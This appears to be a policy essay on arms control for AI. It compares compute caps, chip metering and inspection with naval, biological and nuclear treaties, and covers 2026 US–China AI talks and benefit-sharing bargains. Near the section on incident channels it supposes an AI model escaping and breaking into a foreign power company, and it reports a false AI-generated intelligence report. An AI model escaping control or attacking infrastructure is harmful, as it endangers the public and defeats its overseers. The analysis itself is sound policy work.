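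In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limits, despite such savings, because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where they are and how the base is guarded, which would help in an attack. The rival can't trust the limit without enough access, but too much access makes the inspected state less safe than it would be in an arms race.

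The payoffs used earlier for trade show how this can leave no room for a deal. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 a year, cheating is worth 5 until the others notice, a race is worth 1, and next year counts for 0.9 of this one. Let x be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in any one year. Suppose that the access they need costs each side sx a year in exposed secrets. A government then keeps the agreement if

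9x(2 − sx) ≥ 2.

The right side is what a rival gains this year by cheating. On the left, 2 − sx is how much better the agreement is than a race, after subtracting the harm done by inspection, and 9 is the weight of all later years (0.9 divided by 0.1). If revealing secrets to inspectors does no harm (s = 0), catching one cheat in nine each year is enough. With s at 4, inspectors have to catch between one in six and one in three. Catching fewer doesn't deter cheating, and the access needed to catch more makes the agreement hardly worth keeping. With s at 5, no rate works, and the two sides race although both would rather not.

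Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. But these are only three cases, and arms control can also fail for reasons other than secrecy, such as when a state signs because it intends to cheat.

### The historical record

| Agreement | What the parties counted | Who checked | What the checks missed | How it ended or stands |
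|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage and guns of large warships | No inspectors; diplomats, spies and published budgets | Overweight cruisers | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing | Nobody | A Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff | In force, still without inspections |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side's inspectors until 2001, and satellites | A Russian cruise missile, for several years, by the American account | The United States left in 2019 |
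| IAEA safeguards in Iraq before 1991 | Nuclear material that Iraq declared | IAEA inspectors, about twice a year | A secret programme to enrich uranium | War, then much stronger inspections |
| IAEA inspections in Iraq after 1991 | Anything nuclear, anywhere | IAEA inspectors with special UN powers | A plan for a quick bomb, until a defection in 1995 | Inspectors left in 1998, returned in 2002 and left before the invasion of 2003 |

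### Counting battleships

Battleships suited a treaty because they took years to build, in yards that foreign diplomats could watch. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the negotiators specified that this weight included all equipment but not fuel.

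The competition then moved to ships that the treaty limited less. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons, but a navy could have as many as it liked, so all five powers built cruisers up to the limit. Some went over it. In 1936 an Italian cruiser stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that it weighed well over 10,000 tons.

Japan left the treaty openly, after the other powers refused to let it have as many ships as they had. It gave two years' notice, which allowed them time to plan new battleships. In 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and built it behind screens. The treaty had limited battleship building for about 14 years, a respectable record for an agreement without inspectors, though it ended shortly before the war it might have prevented.

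### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and set no limits that could be checked by counting weapons. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they seemed to have little military use, so the United States thought it was risking little by signing an unverified ban. The Soviet Union also signed, then expanded its programme. Wasil and colleagues describe how Biopreparat, a covert organisation that operated from 1973 to 1991, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

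An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant but couldn't prove it, and Moscow blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A second defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have sent each other annual reports on their laboratories since 1987, but a state with a secret programme can leave it out. In 1991 the members asked experts to study ways to check compliance. The United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001. Wasil and colleagues record two reasons: inspections might have exposed companies' trade secrets, and a cheat could still have hidden a large programme at sites it had no duty to declare.

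### Missiles at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors can check a ban more easily than a limit on numbers, because finding one banned missile proves a breach. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. To check that no SS-20s were leaving the factory, American inspectors lived near the gate, measured vehicles large enough to carry one, and took limited X-ray images of some of the sealed canisters. They could tell which missile was inside without learning much about how it worked. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah.

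These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and some officials dated the first tests to 2008. Russia denied it. The United States did not publicly name the missile until 2017, partly to protect its sources, and this secrecy also made its accusation harder to prove.

Inspections can also stop before a treaty ends. In 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the next year it suspended its participation because of Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could still confirm that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

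### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to members that give up the bomb. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha to check the reactor fuel Iraq had declared, and they found it all in place. They had no practical way to search the buildings next door, where Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a weapon.

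After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council let nuclear inspectors go anywhere in the country. A defector told the Americans about large magnets for enriching uranium, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The International Atomic Energy Agency dismantled the programme over the next few years. But it didn't learn until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, that Iraq had planned in 1990 to take the reactor fuel it had declared to the agency and make a bomb between inspections.

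Iraq accepted this access because it had lost a war, but still obstructed it. It complained that the inspectors were spies. This was the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it was justified. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission that searched for Iraq's other weapons to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The United States and Britain had already bombed some of those forces' sites, the month after the inspectors' last big dispute with Baghdad.

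The inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States invaded that month. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar but milder case in Iran, where the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Accurate inspection does little good if the other side doesn't believe the results or wants something other than compliance.

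### What inspectors could count in AI

AI chips, like battleships, are easier to track than germs because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and the largest collections of them sit in enormous buildings. A treaty could base its limits on the number of chips, the electricity their data centres use, or the number of calculations in each training run.

The parties could, for example, ban training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a run of that size would need 50,000 of them for about two months and draw perhaps 70 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A party breaking the ban could use 5,000 chips, which are much easier to hide, but the run would take 19 months.

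In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware by how close they are to working. Power meters and infrared images can already reveal a large computing cluster, but not whether it is training an AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no study that measures how often these methods would raise a false alarm.

Cloud companies also keep records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records would help check ordinary firms, but they don't cover machines that a developer or an army owns. Software can recognise training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. The tests involved ten kinds of model on cooperative systems, and nobody has systematically tried the software on an operator who was disguising the work.

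Inspectors would have the most trouble checking what the chips are doing. The same machines can answer customers' questions, plan military operations or run experiments for the next model, and they can switch between these tasks within minutes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that states find a technology hardest to limit when its civilian and military forms look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then need extensive access to spot a breach, and that access also reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement. In the calculation above, s is probably very high for a data centre that serves both banks and the army.

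Inspectors can't count algorithms, because an algorithm might be a few hundred lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head. An inspector who saw one could also take that knowledge home.

### What the hardware can do, and what it lacks

To get around this, a chip could record how much computing it had done, without revealing to inspectors what the computing was for. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because they are accessible through the chip's built-in software.

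One better design would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each block with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design would place the chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

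The second part of that estimate may be too long if chip sales keep growing. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and every maker, including Huawei, fits the meters, chips made before metering began would provide only about 9 per cent of total compute two years later. But if a treaty stopped the growth, unmetered chips would remain a large share of the total for years. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on the meters before the cap.

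Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what the chips did, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data and the weights at various stages.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer has to match each fingerprint to a run in its records, and a computer that both sides trust repeats short pieces of the run to confirm it.

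Inspectors would not need to see the weights, much as they didn't need to open the missile canisters. But they would need an accurate list of chips to sample from, and nobody has shown that the scheme would withstand a government trying to defeat it. Ansari places this kind of proof among the least mature mechanisms, although it is the one a treaty would need most.

A government could break any seal with enough time and money. Ansari argues that seals should meet the IAEA's standard, which requires only that they show evidence of tampering. That seems right for a treaty, where a broken seal would itself be grounds for complaint, but only if inspectors return soon enough for the complaint to matter.

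### A rival with better algorithms

If the United States and China both capped training runs at 10²⁶ calculations, and inspectors correctly confirmed that both complied, China could still build more capable models by finding better ways to train. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, after two years a Chinese model trained at the cap would be as good as one that would have needed eight times as much compute under the old methods. The plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the multiple could be anywhere from three to 28.

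Naval designers did something similar under the Versailles treaty, which limited Germany to warships of 10,000 tons. In the late 1920s, German engineers used welding and diesel engines to fit battleship-sized guns on a ship that the British nicknamed a "pocket battleship". They also cheated a little on the weight, but most of the advantage came from legal methods.

China would not have broken the cap in this case, so the United States would have no breach to complain about. The cap would still have slowed AI progress. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or twice a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms double the effect of that compute 1.5 times a year. A cap that held would stop the growth in compute but not the improvement in algorithms, so effective compute would double 1.5 times a year instead of 3.5.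 That considerable slowdown might not last, because developers who could no longer add chips would put more effort into algorithms, and AI systems might do much of that research themselves. However, some of the past improvement in algorithms came from methods that only help in very large runs, which would make the cap more effective.

The parties could lower the cap on a schedule, for example by half every eight months. The reduction should happen automatically unless both agree to postpone it, because a government whose algorithms are ahead will find reasons to delay. Even then, each side would have to guess how fast the other's algorithms are improving, since it cannot observe this directly.

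Rivals could also limit each country's total AI compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so this would slow the search for better algorithms as well as their use. But it would restrict hospitals and shops along with frontier developers, and governments would resist it much more.

Of these options, only testing finished models would catch a dangerous ability regardless of how the developer achieved it. Testers can give a model tasks through an ordinary connection without seeing its weights or code, so testing exposes less than a laboratory search would. But the testers would have to know the model exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state can't refuse, but no government used this right in the convention's first 25 years. A similar right for AI would work only if governments were more willing to accuse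 each other.

Informants may reveal some violations that other checks miss. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and much of Iraq's weapons programme, and an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme. Hundreds of researchers would know about a major advance in a large AI laboratory, and some of them change employers or countries. Negotiators could promise informants protection, but relying on them is risky, because the first important defector from Biopreparat came 16 years after the programme began.

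A cap on training compute would therefore give the parties time, which they would have to use to agree on tests. If they treated the cap as permanent, a country could become far more capable while passing every inspection.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are nowhere near such a treaty. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China objected there to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

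The United States and China discussed AI again in September 2026, this time in trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

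Both governments put these two steps in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts, which are nearly the same. The American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026", as in the Chinese one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

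According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

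Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither country would launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second description would leave out most individual strikes.

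VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. When a reporter in Shenzhen asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

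Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that the leaders issued a written declaration with Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks.

It isn't clear whether the exchange on AI promised for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments may count that as the exchange. But by late November there was no public report of a separate meeting between delegations, like the one in Geneva in 2024. The new US–China Board of Trade, by contrast, held its first talks on agriculture in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)).

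### Whether the talks change anything

Sceptics can cite Trump, who wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Nothing the US and Chinese governments have announced since would slow a training run or let anyone inspect a data centre. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

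An essay in War on the Rocks agrees that an incident channel isn't arms control, but considers it useful as confidence-building. Both countries want to win the AI competition, but they also want to avoid a war caused by a machine's mistake. The essay says that a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly caused a war between them in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. An incident channel suits this kind of danger because neither side gains much by breaking the agreement. It doesn't have to meet the strict conditions that a cap on training would.

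Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. Without a federal law requiring such reports, the American government might learn of an incident from the press or from China.

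Secrecy complicates warnings as well as inspections. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had escaped and broken into a Chinese power company, it would also reveal what the model could do. A government that had ordered such an attack could use the same channel to claim it was an accident. To be believed, the government giving the warning would have to offer evidence, such as the model's logs, or visibly shut the model down. American officials would be reluctant to share logs from their most advanced models, so the two sides should agree in advance on what they would hand over.

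The understanding on military decisions is weaker because outsiders cannot tell whether a person approved a strike, or whether that person had time to consider it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on an AI system's recommendations. A shared principle might still influence how both armies draft their own rules, but only if they put it in writing.

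The case for the talks is sound, but so far it rests mostly on what they could become. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, and that the dialogue could at least help both governments understand the risks. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. Nobody could be sure then that the treaty would follow, but both governments knew the line worked because operators at each end tested it every hour.

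## Shared benefits in return for restraint

The United States and China could each give up something the other fears, but most countries have no frontier developer to restrain. They can only promise not to build advanced AI later, in return for a share of its benefits. Such bargains are hard to design because some of those benefits would also help the recipient break its promise.

### What a supplier can share

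| What the supplier shares | Nuclear example | AI example | How much it helps the recipient build the dangerous thing | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants for power lines | A share of developers' profits | Little, if nobody will sell it the key inputs | It can stop future payments |
| Finished services | Electricity, medical isotopes | Answers from a model the developer runs | Little for nuclear energy, more for AI | Yes, at once |
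| Access to equipment | A research reactor | Chips, or time on a computing cluster | A lot | Rented time yes, delivered machines no |
| Know-how | Training in how to separate plutonium | Training methods, model weights | Most | No |

Sharing finished services is riskier in AI than in nuclear energy. A country can't make a bomb out of electricity from a foreign power station, but its engineers can use a leading model to write code for their own training runs, or train a new model on the leading model's answers.

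### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency became the IAEA, but governments did most of the sharing in this "Atoms for Peace" programme through bilateral deals. The United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries, including Iran, Pakistan and Israel. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, governments also published previously secret methods, including ways to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

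Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, the United States provided the heavy water it needed, and American laboratories trained more than a thousand Indian scientists. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had the right to inspect it. India then built its own plant to separate the reactor's plutonium. When it exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and claimed to have kept its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept running the reactor until 2010.

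The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India never joined, contains the conditions that India's contracts lacked. Its main articles set out who gives what:

- **Article I** forbids the nuclear-weapon states to hand over weapons or help others make them. The treaty recognises five, those that had tested a weapon before 1967.
- **Article II** commits every other member not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
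- **Article III** requires those other members to accept IAEA inspection of all their civil nuclear material, and makes exports conditional on inspection.
- **Article IV** recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members must facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
- **Article V** promises to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. Nobody ever claimed them.
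- **Article VI** commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.
- **Article X** allows withdrawal. It also called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last.

The remaining articles deal with regional treaties, amendments, membership and languages.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the obligations of members without nuclear weapons more precisely than those of the five nuclear-armed members. Inspectors can check whether a country is complying with Articles II and III, but Article IV sets no amount of aid and Article VI sets no date for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, yet none of the five has disarmed. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without weapons lost the chance to let it expire if the five didn't meet their obligations.

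In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. It's hard to say how much of this restraint came from the benefits promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan received reactors without joining, so civil aid was never reserved for members. Some members, such as West Germany and Japan, also relied on American protection, and most members probably valued their neighbours' promises not to build bombs more than any reactor.

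### A reserve of reactor fuel

Article IV leaves a large gap, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply has a respectable reason to build them. The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to remove that reason.

In 2006, an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a nuclear fuel bank run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if governments would add $100 million. The bank opened in Kazakhstan and received its uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large reactor. A country can buy fuel at the market price if politics has interrupted its normal supply, it can't find another seller, and inspectors have found no diversion of its nuclear material. The IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China so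 that the fuel could leave Kazakhstan.

Buyers don't have to give up enrichment. Several developing countries had opposed any such condition because they saw it as an attack on their rights under Article IV. The bank therefore offers insurance without requiring any new restraint. No country drew on it in its first five years, but that may only mean the commercial market was working.

### Whether civil aid helped spread the bomb

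In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that taking part in at least one raised a country's likelihood of starting a weapons programme by about 500 per cent. The risk stays small because few countries ever start one. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in a given year would rise to 6 in 1,000. The effect was stronger for countries that faced military threats, and even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. Fuhrmann's explanation is that aid gives a country trained people and lowers the cost of a bomb, and a later crisis tempts the country to build one.

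In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) also found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA's own aid programme were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

One reply is that the causation may run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help. This is hard to rule out because such governments hide their intentions. Another reply is that the danger comes from a much narrower group of transfers, which Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, identified as weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants that can make such material.

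Nicholas Miller (2017) found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. These programmes attract foreign attention, and they depend on imported fuel and parts that suppliers can cut off.

Miller's finding can be reconciled with Fuhrmann's because Fuhrmann counted cooperation of every kind, including training and research reactors, while Miller looked at countries producing electricity. Recipients keep their training after relations with a supplier break down, but they still need fuel for their power stations. If both findings are right, suppliers should share things that recipients will need them to keep providing. For AI, that favours giving access to models over sharing weights or training methods.

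### Seabed minerals and virus samples

Poorer countries have often wanted the technology itself. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats deep-seabed minerals as the "common heritage of mankind". Here the countries with the technology accepted the limits, because their companies could mine only with an international authority's permission. A company had to propose two sites of equal value, and the authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining business, the Enterprise. The company also had to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy it on the open market.

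President Reagan refused to sign, partly because of this duty, and most other industrial countries stayed out. A second agreement in 1994 dropped the duty. The Enterprise would have to buy technology on the open market or get it through joint ventures, and members promised only to cooperate. Most industrial countries then joined, though the United States still hasn't ratified the convention. Developing countries may have accepted the change because metal prices had fallen and mining looked decades off. They were right about the timing, since nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by 2025. AI developers already earn large revenues, so a duty to hand over their methods would probably meet more resistance.

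The Pandemic Agreement shows how the order in which each side delivers can delay a bargain. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

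According to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article hostile to the agreement, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a targeted 20 per cent of its production in a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. An annex has to specify how this would work, including which manufacturers count as participants.

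Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. Countries can't consider ratifying the agreement until then, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*.

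KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the main dispute. Richer countries want an open database that scientists can use immediately, as they did when Chinese researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Poorer countries remember that they waited for vaccines while rich ones bought several times what they needed. Some of them want to restrict the database to users who have signed a contract with WHO.

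A country that publishes a pathogen's genetic sequence can't take it back, but the vaccines come months later, if at all. Indonesia objected to this in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after an Australian company used one to develop a vaccine. WHO members responded in 2011 with a system under which companies that use influenza samples promise vaccines or other help. There has been no influenza pandemic since, so it isn't known whether companies would keep those promises in one.

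The annex negotiators still disagree about basic matters. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, which makes the promised vaccines less certain.

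### Paying a laggard to stay out of the race

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) apply the nuclear bargain to technology races in *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, a leader and a laggard compete to develop a technology, and the competition creates danger. The leader can share some of the technology if the laggard drops out. Stafford and Trager find that both can gain from this deal when the laggard is far behind, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect.

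A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose leading in AI is worth 100 to either country, and that each loses 15 by racing, through spending and added risk of disaster. A laggard with a 20 per cent chance of winning will race, because its expected gain of 20 is more than the 15 it loses. Now suppose the leader gives the laggard benefits worth 25, which the laggard keeps even if it races. Winning would then add only 75, and a 20 per cent chance of that is worth 15, so the laggard no longer gains by racing. The leader is also better off, because it keeps 75, compared with the 65 it could expect from a race (80 per cent of 100, less 15).

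| Laggard's chance of winning | Most the leader would pay | Price if a cheat keeps the benefits | Price if a cheat loses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| 45% | 60 | 67 | 30 |
| 20%, rising to 30% because the leader shares know-how | 35 | 50 | Know-how can't be withdrawn |

If the leader can't take back the benefits it shares, it won't offer a close rival enough to stop it from racing, because that would mean giving up more than the leader gains by avoiding the race. Sharing know-how can also ruin a deal with a rival that is far behind, because it improves that rival's chances in the race. If the leader can withdraw the benefits, it can offer much less and even a close rival will accept. This assumes that the leader detects cheating in time and that the rival trusts the leader not to withdraw the benefits while the rival complies.

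China is close behind the United States in frontier AI. *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, by Cronin and Lai, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that China's lag has narrowed from about nine months to four or five. American officials are unlikely to offer China enough to make it stop developing frontier models, and Chinese officials would be foolish to rely on benefits that Washington could cut off.

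The bargain suits countries that are further behind, and their promise not to train models above a certain level of ability would become more valuable as training needs less compute. The promise may seem to add little now, because Belfield projected that by 2030 a leading training run could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which few states could afford. But if better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 2,200 in three years. Suppliers would therefore do well to secure the promise early, before the country has a programme to defend. Basing benefits on how close countries are to success would also give them a reason to start a programme.

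Like the IAEA, Belfield's proposed international AI agency would promote research and access as well as checking safeguards.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) covers a wider range of reasons for sharing. Governments may want to support development, to help poorer countries control their own technology, or to gain partners and bring countries into agreements. They can share resources such as compute, access to finished systems, or some of the money made from AI. These aims can conflict, because a country needs chips and trained engineers to control its own technology, and those are the benefits a supplier would least like to provide in return for restraint.

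### China's offer

The World AI Cooperation Organization offers benefits without asking for restraint. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August China counted 38 founders, none from the G7 or the EU.

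China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A Chinese spokesman quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* said China was the first to do so. Russia's government has also accepted it, Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* reports.

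Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on the BRICS countries, describes the terms of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Any state can join, and each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Members pay annual dues and settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Neither account mentions a limit on the AI systems members may train.

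China's offers are fairly modest so far. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Sytnik also reports centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Depending on what the courses teach, they could help countries build their own models.

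*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies, laws and declarations shortly before the signing. It found that only the plan and an earlier Chinese declaration were open to every state, had no test of political values and put development first. It gave the plan one point out of five for its machinery, because there was no budget or voting rules yet. The agreement has since added some of these, but Sytnik points out that it neither caps how much a single donor may give nor creates an independent scientific body. With the headquarters in Shanghai, China could have much more influence than its one vote suggests.

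A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*. This resembles the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but without a commitment like the one in Article II, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them.

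China's offer of training and open models with no conditions is attractive to countries that want AI. It also makes it harder to secure restraint in return for shared benefits, because countries that accept the offer have less reason to agree to American conditions. Kazakhstan has joined both the Chinese organization and the American-led Pax Silica. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica. That condition would protect American influence but wouldn't limit dangerous AI development.

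Cronin and Lai, of the Hudson Institute, warn that countries that build on Chinese chips, cloud services and models will find it hard to switch away from them. They want the United States to offer its own full package of these technologies, based on a planned initiative called AI Spark, and say the aim is to avoid creating dependence. But a country that ran everything on American systems would be just as exposed, as the 19-day suspension of June 2026 showed.

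### Giving up frontier training for guaranteed access

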